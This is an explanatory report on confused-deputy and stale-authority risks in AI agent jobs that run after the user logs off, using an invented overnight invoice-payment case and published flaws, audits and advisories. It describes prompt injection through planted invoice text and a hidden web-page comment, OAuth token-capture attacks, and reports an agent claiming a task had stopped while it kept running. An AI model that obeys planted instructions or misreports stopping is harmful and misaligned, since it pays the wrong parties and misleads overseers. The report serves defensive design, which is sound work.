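# Confused-deputy risk in AI jobs that run after the user's session has ended

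## Confused deputies and jobs that outlive a session

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other programs, such as reading a mailbox, editing code or paying a bill. Each action needs authority, meaning a permission that another program will accept. Part of an agent's authority comes from the person who set the task. The rest belongs to the agent itself or to the organization that runs it, and often exceeds the person's own. A confused deputy is a program that, at another party's request, uses its own authority to do something that party has no right to do.

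Engineers met the confused-deputy problem on shared computers in the 1970s, before language models existed. It is harder to spot in a background job, which is work that an agent carries out or continues after the user's session has ended. By the time the worker (the process that picks up and runs the job) acts, the user's rights may have changed, and the user is not there to ask.

### Hardy's compiler

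The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Anyone running the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The engineers also had the compiler write statistics on language feature use to a second file, (SYSX)STAT, whose name they built into the program. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own home directory. SYSX also held the system's billing information, in (SYSX)BILL.

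A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system opened it because the compiler held the license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Every check worked correctly. The user was allowed to run the compiler and name an output file, and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. The operating system's rule applied only to the program making the request. The request did not record that the file name had come from the user, so the system did not check the user's rights.

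Hardy considers the obvious repairs, and each one fails. The compiler could refuse to write in any other directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse only (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The output code was correct when the programmers wrote it, but on Hardy's account it became wrong when the engineers added the license, and to notice this they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

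Hardy thought the underlying problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. Its license was ambient authority, which a program can use merely by naming a resource, without showing which grant it relies on. (A grant is a recorded decision that a named party may perform named actions.) Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats" and state whether it was using its own license or the user's rights. Some applications soon needed more than two hats, and other things besides files needed protection. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorize the holder to use it. With capabilities, the user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user who has no capability for BILL cannot give the compiler one.

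### The definition

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, reduces the story to four conditions. Write a privilege as a pair (o, r), an operation o on a resource r, and write Priv(p) for the set of privileges that a party p holds. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U): the user lacks the privilege;
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D): the deputy has it;
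3. U sends a request to D;
4. as a consequence of that request, D executes (o, r).

In Hardy's case, o is writing and r is the billing file. The conditions require only a mismatch between who holds the right and who caused its use, so they can be met without malice or a bug.

Read literally, they wrongly include ordinary delegation. A customer cannot move money inside the banking system, but a payment gateway can, and it does so because the customer clicked a button. Gallo therefore also counts what a requester has the right to *cause*, not only what the requester may do directly. The customer has the right to cause the payment, so the gateway acts properly. The compiler also acts properly when it writes its statistics, because that is its own housekeeping and the user did not pick the file. Overwriting BILL fails the test because the user picked the target and had no right to cause the change.

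MITRE's *CWE-441*, an entry in a public catalog of software weaknesses, focuses on the loss of the requester's identity. An intermediary receives a request, fails to preserve where it came from, and forwards it as though it were the intermediary's own. In the entry's example, untrusted code on a chip may not read certain protected registers. The code instructs a memory controller to copy them, and the transfer succeeds because the controller starts it under its own identity. This complements Gallo's conditions, because a service that no longer knows who made the request can check only the intermediary's rights. MITRE adds that most vulnerabilities that need an active attacker could be considered confused deputies, since the vulnerable program already has the right to run code or open files. Because that reading is so broad, there is good reason to keep the narrower test of what the requester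 may cause.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how agents change this problem. A compiler follows fixed code, whereas an agent chooses its actions probabilistically, based on the text in front of the model. Authority is spread over people, operators, services and sub-agents (agents started by other agents). The hostile request can arrive inside an email or a document instead of as a command. So the "request" in the third condition has to include text that an agent merely reads while doing something else.

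### What logout ends

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that party may do what it requests. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, frames the question for a service as whether an agent may perform an action "on behalf of this entity at this time". A session is the period from login until logout or timeout, during which an application treats incoming requests as coming from a user it has already authenticated.

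Agents commonly reach other services with tokens issued under OAuth, an internet standard set out in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012). OAuth lets a user give one application limited use of resources held by another service without handing over a password. Once the user approves, an authorization server issues an access token, a short-lived credential that the application presents to the service with each request. The server may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the application uses to get new access tokens without the user being present. A token's scope limits what the token permits. A read-only scope, for example, might let an application view invoices but not pay them.

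Logout ends the session. The user must authenticate again before the application will accept new instructions, but the other items normally carry on:

- An access token usually works until it expires, with its scope unchanged, because the receiving service validates the token and need not know about the session.
- A refresh token may last much longer. According to Auth0's *Refresh Token with Token Flow (/oauth/token) Still Works after Back-Channel Logout*, a support article from a company that sells login services, an application can go on using the refresh tokens from a session after logout has invalidated that session.
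- The ambient authority of a worker belongs to the worker's own account, which no user's logout touches.
- A capability lasts until its holder gives it up or somebody revokes it, unless the designer tied it to the session.

Refresh tokens can survive logout by design. The OpenID Foundation publishes a standard for back-channel logout, in which the login provider notifies applications directly instead of going through the user's browser. Auth0 quotes the standard's rule that refresh tokens issued with the property *offline_access*, which an application requests so that it can work in the user's absence, "normally SHOULD NOT be revoked". A user who expects logging out to stop everything is therefore mistaken, but without this rule many useful overnight jobs would stop at the end of the working day.

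Logging off also doesn't change the user's rights. An employee who may approve payments at five o'clock can log in again from home at six and still approve them. More important for security, an access token can outlast the right it was based on. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the draft that would replace the 2012 standard, explains that checking policy on every call adds significant overhead in a distributed system. Under OAuth, the authorization server therefore evaluates policy only when it creates an access token, and the service afterwards just validates the token. If the right is withdrawn a minute later, it can remain usable until the token expires.

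When an application renews its access, the authorization server can recheck whether to grant it. In the draft's renewal flow, the server authenticates the application and validates the refresh token. Whether the server also receives notice that the user's employment changed last night depends on how the organization has connected its systems. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives further reasons why a valid credential is not enough to justify an action. Another agent may already have spent the full amount authorized for the task, or an earlier attempt may have succeeded.

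### Jobs that run without their user

Four kinds of background job are common in 2026, and they need authority at different points. In a batch request, an application sends a provider a large set of model queries and collects the answers later. The batch itself only produces text, so authority becomes an issue when a program acts on the answers. A cloud coding agent works on a copy of a software project on a remote machine and needs credentials for the project to publish its changes. A scheduled task is a saved instruction that starts at a set time, such as every week, so its author may be absent from every run. In a long-running protocol task, an agent uses a shared protocol to ask another agent or a tool to do something lengthy. It receives an identifier and comes back later for the result, and the connection can close in the meantime.

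*Richard* (Chen, 2026) describes a small prototype of a phone voice assistant that separates jobs from sessions. Its task service gives each request an identifier and runs the work in a process independent of the voice connection. Users have separate controls for ending the conversation, muting notifications and canceling the task, and canceling does not undo changes already made in outside services. Chen tested the separation with a programming request. A script closed the connection after work had begun, and the server continued, starting the agent and running a terminal command. The job then failed because the model service stopped responding, and Chen canceled a second attempt after more than twelve minutes. Neither attempt produced any files. The test shows a job using tools after its user's connection had closed, but it provides little evidence about success rates.

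Existing identity standards suit such jobs less well than they suit a conversation. According to South, OAuth works well for agents inside one organization that act while the user waits, but may fall short when the work is asynchronous. Long tasks can outlive their first access tokens, so someone has to arrange to renew them without giving the agent more power than the task needs. Gallo points out that the process that will perform a later step may not exist yet when the earlier step finishes. In that case, the system has no specific worker to tie the user's authority to in advance.

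The rest of this discussion uses an invented but ordinary case. Dana, who works in accounts, asks an agent at 17:00 to match 400 invoices overnight and pay those under $500. She logs off at 17:05 and loses her payment rights at 18:30. The worker runs the job from 02:00 to 04:00. Invoice 212 contains planted text, meaning instructions that someone wrote into the document hoping the model would treat them as part of its task. Access tokens last 60 minutes and the refresh token lasts 90 days. These lifetimes are assumptions, since OAuth lets the authorization server set both.

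| Time | Event | Dana's session | Dana's right to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:00 | Dana gives the instruction; the agent holds an access token and a refresh token | open | yes |
| 17:05 | Dana logs off | closed | yes |
| 18:00 | The 17:00 access token expires | closed | yes |
| 18:30 | Dana loses her payment rights | closed | no |
| 02:00 | The worker starts and needs a new credential | closed | no |
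| about 03:03 | At an even pace, the worker reaches invoice 212 | closed | no |
| 04:00 | The worker finishes | closed | no |
| 90 days later | The refresh token expires | closed | no |

The 17:00 access token expires half an hour before Dana's rights change at 18:30, so the worker cannot use it to pay the invoices at 02:00. The worker must use either a new token obtained with the refresh token or a credential of its own. If it uses Dana's tokens, it has to renew at least once more, at about 03:00, because a 60-minute token cannot cover a two-hour run. The authorization server could refuse any of these renewals, provided that it has a record of the 18:30 change.

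### Adding time to the definition

At 17:00 there is nothing wrong with Dana's job. She has the right to pay, and she asks for payments. By 02:00 the right has gone. Gallo's conditions do not settle which moment counts, because the privilege sets in them carry no times. The obvious extension, which is not in Gallo's paper, is to add them. Write Priv(p, t) for the privileges of p at time t, and let the user send the request at t₀ and the deputy act at t₁. A confused deputy then occurs when:

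1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U, t₁): the user lacks the privilege when the deputy acts;
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D, t₁): the deputy has it at that moment;
3. U sends a request to D at t₀, where t₀ ≤ t₁;
4. as a consequence of that request, D executes (o, r) at t₁.

For Dana, t₀ is 17:00 and t₁ is any moment between 02:00 and 04:00. If the payment service still accepts the worker's credential, every payment the worker makes for her meets all four conditions. For the second condition, it doesn't matter whether the credential is the worker's own or derives from Dana's approval at 17:00, because Gallo treats possession of a token as the power to use it. The timed version covers both Hardy's user, who never had the right, and Dana, who had it and lost it. It also covers the planted text in invoice 212 if U is the person who wrote the text, who never had the right to cause a payment.

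One objection to judging at t₁ is that a manager's approval often binds a company after the manager has moved on, and few firms would want every order an employee placed to lapse when that employee changes role. The definition allows for this, but only if someone has ruled that the earlier instructions stand. If the company has ruled that instructions given before 18:30 stand, Dana still has the right at 02:00 to cause those particular payments. Gallo also leaves open whether withdrawing a right blocks only later steps, invalidates work already handed on, or cancels the whole chain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is stricter about long chains of delegation, requiring that permission changes in the middle of a task interrupt the agents rather than accepting a check at the beginning as enough.

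*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival definition, in which an agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a resource that the authenticated user behind the task is not allowed to access. The paper groups logged-out users with web pages and outside files as unauthenticated sources, and it assumes an agent that works in turns, finishing each action before starting the next. These are reasonable simplifications for a chat assistant. But at 02:00 Dana has been logged out for almost nine hours, so the definition does not apply to her job, whatever the worker pays. For background work, the definition can count Dana as the authenticated user if the system authenticated her when she gave the instruction and kept a record of it.

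Others would call Dana's case a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) error. Under the standard definition, in MITRE's *CWE-367*, a program checks the state of a resource before using it, but the state changes in between and invalidates the check. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) applies the term to agents and locates the gap between one tool call and the next. The gap averaged 1.7 seconds in their trials in a simulated Slack workspace. In Dana's case, at least nine hours pass between the instruction and the first payment.

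Santos-Grueiro's *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) extends the term TOCTOU (time-of-check to time-of-use) from changed resources to lost approvals. In the paper's opening example, an agent prepares a software deployment, and then somebody revokes its only approval. The service confirms that the software, the target and the specification are unchanged, and deploys. Dana's invoices would pass a similar check, because the suppliers and amounts are the same at 02:00 as at 17:00. Santos-Grueiro wants the decisive check at the commit, the last moment when a service can still withhold an effect such as a payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, also treats stale authority, meaning rights that have lapsed between approval and action, as a TOCTOU problem.

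The confused-deputy and TOCTOU labels overlap, and one of MITRE's TOCTOU examples could illustrate either. In it, a program with full system privileges handles files for ordinary users. The program checks that a user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. If the user replaces the file with a link to a protected one between those two steps, the program opens the protected file with its own privileges.

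The choice of label still matters because each label suggests a different repair, and neither repair fixes both problems. In Hardy's example, the operating system checked the compiler's license when the compiler opened the file, and the license was current, so there was no gap between check and use to close. The same can happen with Dana's job. Suppose the worker pays from its own account, and the payment service checks that account's rights immediately before each payment. All 400 checks would pass, because the account belongs to the worker and the rights that lapsed at 18:30 were Dana's.

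## How a background job comes to act with the wrong authority

All 400 of those checks give a correct answer about the wrong party. Many failures in background jobs look like this. A check works as its designers intended, but it tests the worker's rights when Dana's matter, or Dana's rights at 17:00 when the worker acts at 02:00. Using the notation from the timed definition (U is the user, t₀ the time of the request and t₁ the time of the action), the failures fall into three groups:

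- Excess authority is a right that the worker holds and the requesting user never had: (o, r) ∉ Priv(U, t) at every time t up to t₁.
- Stale authority is a right that was valid when the user queued or approved the job and has lapsed when the worker acts: (o, r) ∈ Priv(U, t₀), but (o, r) ∉ Priv(U, t₁).
- Misdirected authority is a valid, current right that the worker uses for a purpose the user did not set. Here (o, r) ∈ Priv(U, t₁), so the privilege sets show nothing wrong.

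To detect misdirected authority, a system needs information about both rights and the origin of an instruction. Siu and colleagues base their framework on the principle that the same action can be legitimate or a violation, depending on whose instruction led to it and whether it serves the user's objective.

The groups are defined relative to the user who started the job. If text planted in invoice 212 causes a payment, Dana's authority was misdirected, even though the person who wrote the text never had any right to cause that payment. One event can also belong to two groups. If the worker makes the payment after Dana has lost her rights, the authority is both stale and misdirected, and fixing one fault does not fix the other.

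### Excess authority

Many background workers run under a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. When one account serves a whole organization, it needs every right that any user's job might need, so it can do more than almost any single user. Suppose Dana may make payments of up to $500 each and the worker's account has no limit. Her job can then go wrong without an attacker:

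1. At 17:00 the application confirms that Dana has logged in and puts a message on a queue. The message contains her instruction and her user ID.
2. At 02:00 the worker takes the message from the queue and logs in to the payment service under its own account.
3. The worker finds ten invoices of $480 from one supplier and combines them into a single payment of $4,800 to save on bank fees.
4. The payment service confirms that the worker's account may pay $4,800, and pays.

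Dana could not have made that payment herself. The payment service checked the limit of the account that had logged in, but it should have checked Dana's. The worker had received her ID only as text in a message, and no part of the system used it to check what she was allowed to do.

An ID passed as ordinary text can also change on the way. The security company Quarkslab built a small medical assistant to demonstrate this. Its model could call a tool (a function the surrounding program runs at the model's request) that took a patient number and returned that patient's medical history. A tester logged in as patient 1, asked for another patient's history and received it. The application checked that the user was logged in, but the tool accepted whatever number the model supplied.

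Quarkslab then added a sentence to the model's standing instructions that limited it to the logged-in patient. The direct request failed, but the attack worked again when the tester sent a web page about a diabetes study with the request in a hidden comment. The lasting fix was to make the tool take the patient number from the login session. Quarkslab used a small model from 2024, and a newer one might ignore the hidden comment more often. With the original tool, though, the patients' privacy would still depend on the model ignoring it every time.

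That repair does not work unchanged in a background job. At 02:00 there is no login session from which the tool can read Dana's ID, so a developer who moves the tool into an overnight worker has to get the ID from somewhere else, most easily from the queue message. Using the queue message brings back the original flaw if the model fills in the ID when it calls the tool, or if an outsider can write to the queue.

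Once Dana's session ends, the system loses the most convenient trustworthy record of who she is. Her access tokens also expire overnight, which gives operators a reason to run the job under a service account. But her absence does not create the excess authority, since the medical assistant failed while its user was logged in and using it.

### Connections that mix up users, agents or tools

Developers can avoid a shared service account by keeping a separate token for each user, and many let a platform store those tokens. *Back to the Future*, a 2025 talk by Luo, Wang and colleagues at the Black Hat security conference, examined platforms that offer this service. A token manager obtains and stores the OAuth tokens, and the agent keeps only a connection ID, which is not secret. Each connection represents a token that one tool issued to one agent for one user. To use a connection, the agent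 presents the connection ID and its own API key, which is a password for programs.

The arrangement suits overnight work because the ID and the key both work without the user present. But it is safe only if the right token was put into the connection at the start. Luo and colleagues found 16 vulnerable instances, several of them in Microsoft products.

Five instances allowed one user to capture another's token. For example, an attacker who uses the same agent as Dana starts to connect a payment account. The token manager creates a connection in the attacker's name and produces an approval link, which the attacker sends to Dana. When she opens it, the payment service prompts her for approval, or goes ahead without it if she has approved the application before. The token manager then stores her token in the attacker's connection. That night, the attacker's job uses that connection and pays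 from Dana's account.

The token manager checked a value in the link called *state*, which showed that the approval belonged to the connection that had requested it. In ordinary OAuth, the application also compares this value with the browser session in which the user began. The token manager cannot make that comparison because the session belongs to the agent's website, so it did not verify the person who gave the approval.

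The repair sends the browser back to the agent's website, which identifies the logged-in user. The token manager then compares that user with the one who started the process. This extra step can introduce a new weakness. In two further instances, both at Microsoft and now fixed, an attacker could change the address the browser returned to and collect the victim's login code there. Luo and colleagues recommend that the token manager accept only an exact match for that address, or keep the address out of the user's control.

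In other cases, the outside service could not tell one agent from another. An application registers with each outside service under a client ID, and some token managers use one client ID for all the agents they serve. When Dana approves access for her invoice agent, the payment service records her approval under that client ID. It may then approve an attacker's agent that uses the same ID without asking her again. Luo and colleagues found three instances of this and propose giving each agent its own client ID.

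In the remaining six instances, the attacker registered an agent with a malicious tool. Different tools shared a return address at the token manager, so the token manager could send the attacker's tool a login code that the victim had obtained for a legitimate tool. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, one click on a link let the attacker log in to another organization's agent as the victim, even though that agent admitted only the organization's own users. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too. The general defense is to give every tool of every agent a unique return address.

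All of these attacks need the victim at a browser, so the user's absence matters only after the mix-up. By then the token manager has stored the wrong connection and treats it like any other. A person using the agent might notice an unfamiliar name on the account, but nobody sees that name when a job uses the connection at 02:00.

### Stale authority

Dana's timeline is the simplest case. At 17:00 the application checked whether she was allowed to make the payments. At 02:00 the authorization server checked her refresh token, and the payment service checked the resulting access token before each payment. Every check passed, but none of the later ones tested whether she was still allowed to pay.

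Policy can also change overnight. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, can queue commands for other machines, which it calls nodes. GitLab's *OpenClaw may have stale policy enforcement for queued node actions* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, reports that OpenClaw did not check queued commands against current policy when it delivered them. It could therefore deliver a command that a newer rule prohibited. Dana's job would have the same fault if a finance manager lowered the limit for unattended payments from $500 to $200 at 20:00 and the job still sent larger payments queued under the old limit. OpenClaw's developers added a policy check at delivery. As Santos-Grueiro notes, the node carries out the command after that check, so there is still a shorter gap in which policy could change.

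Sometimes the target changes while the rights and the policy stay the same. In another OpenClaw flaw on Santos-Grueiro's list, a user approved a command that ran a script, and the approval still counted after someone rewrote the script. Dana's job would have the same problem if someone edited a supplier's bank details at 22:00. She approved a payment to the supplier, but the worker would send it to the account on file, which would now belong to someone else.

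A job can invalidate its own approvals. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, five models each grouped two changes to a support ticket into one message, and a reviewer approved both for version 7 of the ticket. The first change created a new version, so the approval for the second no longer applied. LangChain, a common framework for building agents, made the second change anyway in all five cases.

A retry can act on permission that has already been used. At an even pace, Dana's worker reaches invoice 87 at about 02:26. It sends the payment, receives no answer within its time limit and sends the payment again. If the first request went through, the supplier is paid twice. The token was valid both times and nobody had withdrawn the approval, but Dana wanted only one payment, so the first request used up the permission. Delegation can have the same effect. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*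 gives the example of an agent with permission for a single purchase that hands the work to two others, each allowed to buy one item. Checking either agent alone finds nothing wrong, although together they can buy two items.

Many queues also cause repeats by delivering a message again if a worker crashes before confirming it. Information from the original session may be missing the second time. For example, OpenClaw versions from April 2026 did not preserve the session context when they recovered outgoing media messages after a restart, according to *CVE-2026-43583* in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software. An attacker could use the recovered messages to bypass the policy on which tools a group could use. Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that widely used agent frameworks can repeat an action when a run resumes, or complete one after reporting that the run has stopped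 or timed out.

Sub-agents can also outlive the job that started them. Suppose the worker divides the 400 invoices among four sub-agents. At 02:40 an operator learns about Dana's change of role and cancels the job. The worker's process exits, and the dashboard shows the job as stopped. But one sub-agent, running on another machine with its own access token, continues to pay its share of the invoices. The payment service validates that token before each payment. The token passes because it is genuine and has not expired, and it doesn't include whether the job is still running.

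*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested command-line coding agents and found a similar failure on a single computer. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tried to stop a task, it reported success and deleted the task from its list, but the process kept running. OpenAI's Codex CLI stopped the task properly.

Some systems keep sub-agents running by design. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes software for running agents in which a background program owns every session, including those of sub-agents, and sessions continue after the user disconnects. Messages between agents wait in queues until the recipient is active again. Access to files and credentials follows the permissions of the environment in which the agents run. A user who wants work done overnight needs this behavior, but it becomes a fault when the work continues after the authority for it has ended.

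A task may still have effects after an operator has seen every usual sign that it stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a controller receives confirmation that a task has been canceled and revokes the token that started it, and the local process exits. Before the shutdown, however, the task had reserved something with an outside provider and placed a message on a queue. A remote worker can still take the message and complete the transaction. Zhu and Wang call anything that can hold or pass on authority in this way a *carrier*. Canceling the parent job does not close all carriers, which include credentials, queue records, timers, retry records, reservations and webhooks (addresses that one service calls to notify another).

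The user's absence matters more for stale authority than for any other kind of wrong authority. Rights can also lapse during an open session, but an overnight job leaves hours rather than minutes for this to happen. Nobody is watching, either, to notice that a payment has stalled or that a canceled job is still making payments.

### Misdirected authority

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a failure in a task very similar to Dana's job. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. The agent reads a message containing a request for a side effect, such as a payment, and passes the request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit that applied to the original task. A payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The service behind the tool can authenticate the caller but cannot detect that text in a message caused the call.

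In Dana's job the sequence could run as follows, assuming this time that she keeps her payment rights overnight:

1. At 02:00 the worker begins to read and match invoices. This part of the job requires only read access.
2. At about 03:03 it reads invoice 212, which is for $310. The planted text claims that the supplier has changed banks and that an earlier balance of $460 is still due, and it gives an account number.
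3. The worker asks a payment sub-agent to settle the balance. Its message leaves out the read-only limit and does not mention that the account number came from the invoice.
4. The sub-agent sends $460 to the new account, using a current token based on Dana's approval.

The payment service correctly confirmed that the token was valid, that Dana had the right to pay and that the amount was under $500. But Dana had asked for payment of invoices that matched the company's records, and no invoice for $460 did. The service missed the problem because it checked Dana's rights but not where the instruction to pay came from.

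The two versions need different fixes. An agent that only summarizes invoices doesn't need a payment credential, and withholding one would stop the attack. Dana's job has to make payments, so some part of it must have the right to pay, and a control has to tie each payment to a matched invoice and a payee already on file.

Experiments on sub-agents help explain how the read-only limit disappears. In *Ring-0 by Default*, a sub-agent could write outside its working folder exactly when its parent could, in all 45 runs, so a technical restriction on the parent also restricted the sub-agent. A restriction stated only in an instruction is weaker. If Dana's worker is told only to read but holds a token that allows payments, a sub-agent that inherits the token can also make payments, and it receives the instruction only if the worker includes it in its message. A finance sub-agent with its own credential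 is a further risk, because a technical limit on the worker's token would not apply to it.

*Authorization Architectures* describes how the record of what the user allowed can be lost step by step. An agent summarizes the user's task for a sub-agent, which may receive only part of the description and then call a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The record may be gone by the last step even if every step was authenticated.

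The person who plants the text does not have to be online when the job runs. *Always-On Agents* extends this point to memory, the notes that some agents keep between tasks. An attacker can get a false record into memory during an ordinary interaction, and the record may take effect long after the attacker's session ends. If Dana's worker saves the new account number as a fact about the supplier, later jobs may use it even after someone deletes invoice 212. A filter on incoming invoices would not catch the number then, because it is already in the agent's notes.

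With Dana away, nobody sees the unfamiliar account number before the payment goes out, and a mistake can recur for hours. Even at her desk, though, she could easily overlook one wrong payment among 400. Her absence does not make the model more likely to follow planted text; the hidden comment in Quarkslab's demonstration worked during a live session.

### Approvals that never covered the action

Some failures occur even though nothing changes between approval and action, because the approval covered only part of the request. Suppose the agent shows Dana a $480 payment to a supplier at 17:00, and she approves it. The stored request also contains an instruction to make a new bank account the supplier's default, which the approval screen did not display. At 02:00 the worker carries out the whole request. Dana's approval is still valid, and her rights and the request are unchanged, but she never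 approved the new bank account.

Real products have had this fault. Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, asked users to approve a command without showing its arguments, the additional text that determines what a command does. OpenClaw could accept an approval to run something on one machine as approval to run it on another. Of the 17 security advisories that Santos-Grueiro examined, 12 concern approvals that never covered the action taken, and the vendors classified none of the 12 as a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Santos-Grueiro also warns about checks that combine valid parts of separate approvals into an approval that nobody gave.

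This fault can look like excess or misdirected authority, depending on whether Dana had the right to change bank details. It needs separate treatment because rechecking her rights and the approval at 02:00 would give the same results as at 17:00. The worker or the payment service has to compare the complete request with what Dana approved. The agent would have carried out the same hidden instruction if she had stayed logged in, but she might have noticed it that evening instead of the next morning.

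### Routes, symptoms and controls

The symptoms below are what a reviewer might find in the payment records or logs after Dana's job.

| Route | Visible symptom | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Excess: shared service account | A payment above Dana's own limit, under the worker's name | Check Dana's rights as well as the account's |
| Excess: user ID as an ordinary argument | Data or payments that belong to another user | Take the ID from a record that the model cannot change |
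| Excess: one user completes another's connection | A connection that opens someone else's account | Verify that the same person starts and finishes the approval |
| Excess: agents share a client ID | An agent with access that the user does not remember approving | Register a separate client ID for each agent |
| Excess: tools share a return address | A login that the user did not make | Give every tool of every agent its own return address |
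| Stale: right or policy changes after queueing | A payment that Dana or the current policy no longer permits | Check current rights and policy at the commit |
| Stale: target changes after approval | Money in a bank account that was not on file at 17:00 | Tie the approval to the version of the record that Dana saw |
| Stale: retry or redelivery | Two payments for one invoice | Give each payment an identifier that the service accepts only once |
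| Stale: sub-agent outlives its supervisor | Payments after the dashboard shows the job as stopped | Have the payment service refuse requests from a canceled job |
| Misdirected: planted text | A payment with no matching invoice or known payee | Require a matched invoice and a payee already on file |
| Misdirected: sub-agent without the read-only limit | A payment from a step that only needed to read | Give the sub-agent a credential that can only read |
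| Approval never covered the action | A request that differs from the approval screen | Compare the complete request with the approval |

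## How often these failures occur

No published study appears to give a rate for confused-deputy failures in background jobs. Researchers have counted flaws in agent products, examined the source code of agent frameworks, run agents through test tasks and surveyed companies. These studies don't measure how many jobs ran after their users had left, or how many of those jobs used authority they should not have. They show that these failures are possible in common software, and some have turned up in real products, but they don't establish how likely a job like Dana's is to go wrong.

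*Async-RBench* (2026) tests a main agent whose sub-agents report back at different times. On a scale from 0 to 100, agents averaged 8.6 when a report arrived twice, 12.2 when a sub-agent failed, and 60.7 when a sub-agent was only slow. Some of the low scores come from runs in which the main agent quit before the result arrived. Poor handling of repeated messages matters for a job that pays invoices. But these scores measure coordination, and an agent can coordinate well while using rights its user has lost.

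### Flaws that vendors have fixed

The 17 advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected describe flaws that the makers of Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code have already fixed. In 12 of them, the approval never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed: a configuration entry, a script, the search path for programs, a folder link or the operator's policy.

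Santos-Grueiro set the selection rules before reading the advisories. The vendor's advisory or the public vulnerability record had to name a fixed version, an approval or policy, and a lasting effect outside its scope. The rules excluded errors in parsing commands, approvals that an agent forged or granted to itself, and actions that ran without approval. Santos-Grueiro excluded four more advisories that were open to dispute. A language-model agent then applied the same rules to all 21 advisories, and its decisions matched Santos-Grueiro's on 18.

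These rules suit a study of how approvals fail, but they make the collection a poor guide to frequency. They exclude actions without any approval, which may be more common than either group. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, whose code anyone can inspect, so the total may partly reflect how closely people have examined it. An advisory also doesn't record how many people ran the faulty version or how often the fault occurred. For the same reasons, the 12-to-five split is weak evidence that approvals with the wrong scope are more common than stale ones. Santos-Grueiro writes that the advisory study and several of the paper's experiments "estimate no general failure rate". The same applies to the cases from the message systems Kafka and NATS discussed later, which weren't chosen to estimate prevalence.

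Only one of the 17, the OpenClaw flaw described earlier, clearly concerns work that waited in a queue. It let a queued command run after a newer policy had prohibited it. The GitHub advisory lists its severity as low. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.3.22 and added a test for stale commands in the queue.

Flaws closely related to this one, but not involving AI, occurred in Jenkins, a widely used program for building and testing software. Jenkins administrators can approve the scripts that control a build and later revoke that approval. Jenkins (2024) disclosed two flaws that let a user with permission to start builds rebuild an earlier build, or restart one from a particular stage, even though its script was no longer approved. Neither flaw affected scripts that had never been approved, so the problem was stale authority rather than excess authority.

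Jenkins rated both of its flaws as high severity, while OpenClaw's rating was low. These ratings reflect how much damage an attacker could do and how easily, not how often anyone encountered the problem.

### Audits of agent software

An audit can find a missing control before anyone reports an incident. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents to see what happens after a model picks a tool and fills in details such as an amount and an account number. All three restricted which tools the agent could use, but by default none then checked whether policy allowed that amount to go to that account.

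To confirm this, Mellafe Zuvic built a mock merchant system and gave LangChain a prepared model output that would change the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change, and a companion test with LlamaIndex, another agent framework, gave the same result. Mellafe Zuvic did not attack any live service, and describes the findings as gaps for developers to close rather than specific vulnerabilities in the products.

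In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) asked more broadly whether the software limits an agent whose model an attacker fully controls. They considered four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions and a compromised sub-agent. They listed eight protections, including quick revocation and narrower rights at each delegation. Three of the four systems they studied had none of the eight built in. The fourth, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, provides some of them through its authorization rules.

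| System | Audit | Method | Protection by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | Mellafe Zuvic; Dantuluri and Sundi | Code review, a test payout and a scripted run | Limits the available tools, but not the values in a call |
| LlamaIndex | Mellafe Zuvic | Code review and a test payout | Same |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Mellafe Zuvic | Code review | Limits actions and the scope of the key, but does not check each payment |
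| CrewAI | Dantuluri and Sundi | Code inspection | None of the eight protections |
| AutoGen | Dantuluri and Sundi | Code inspection | None of the eight protections |
| MCP | Dantuluri and Sundi | Reading the specification | Short-lived tokens, each valid for one server; partial support for revocation |

The two audits cover six distinct systems, since LangGraph, a companion to LangChain, appears in both. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product meant to fill the gap they describe, but Mellafe Zuvic independently reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph. Dantuluri and Sundi also report that a "default runtime" failed against all four threats, but this adds little because they built the runtime themselves and left the protections out.

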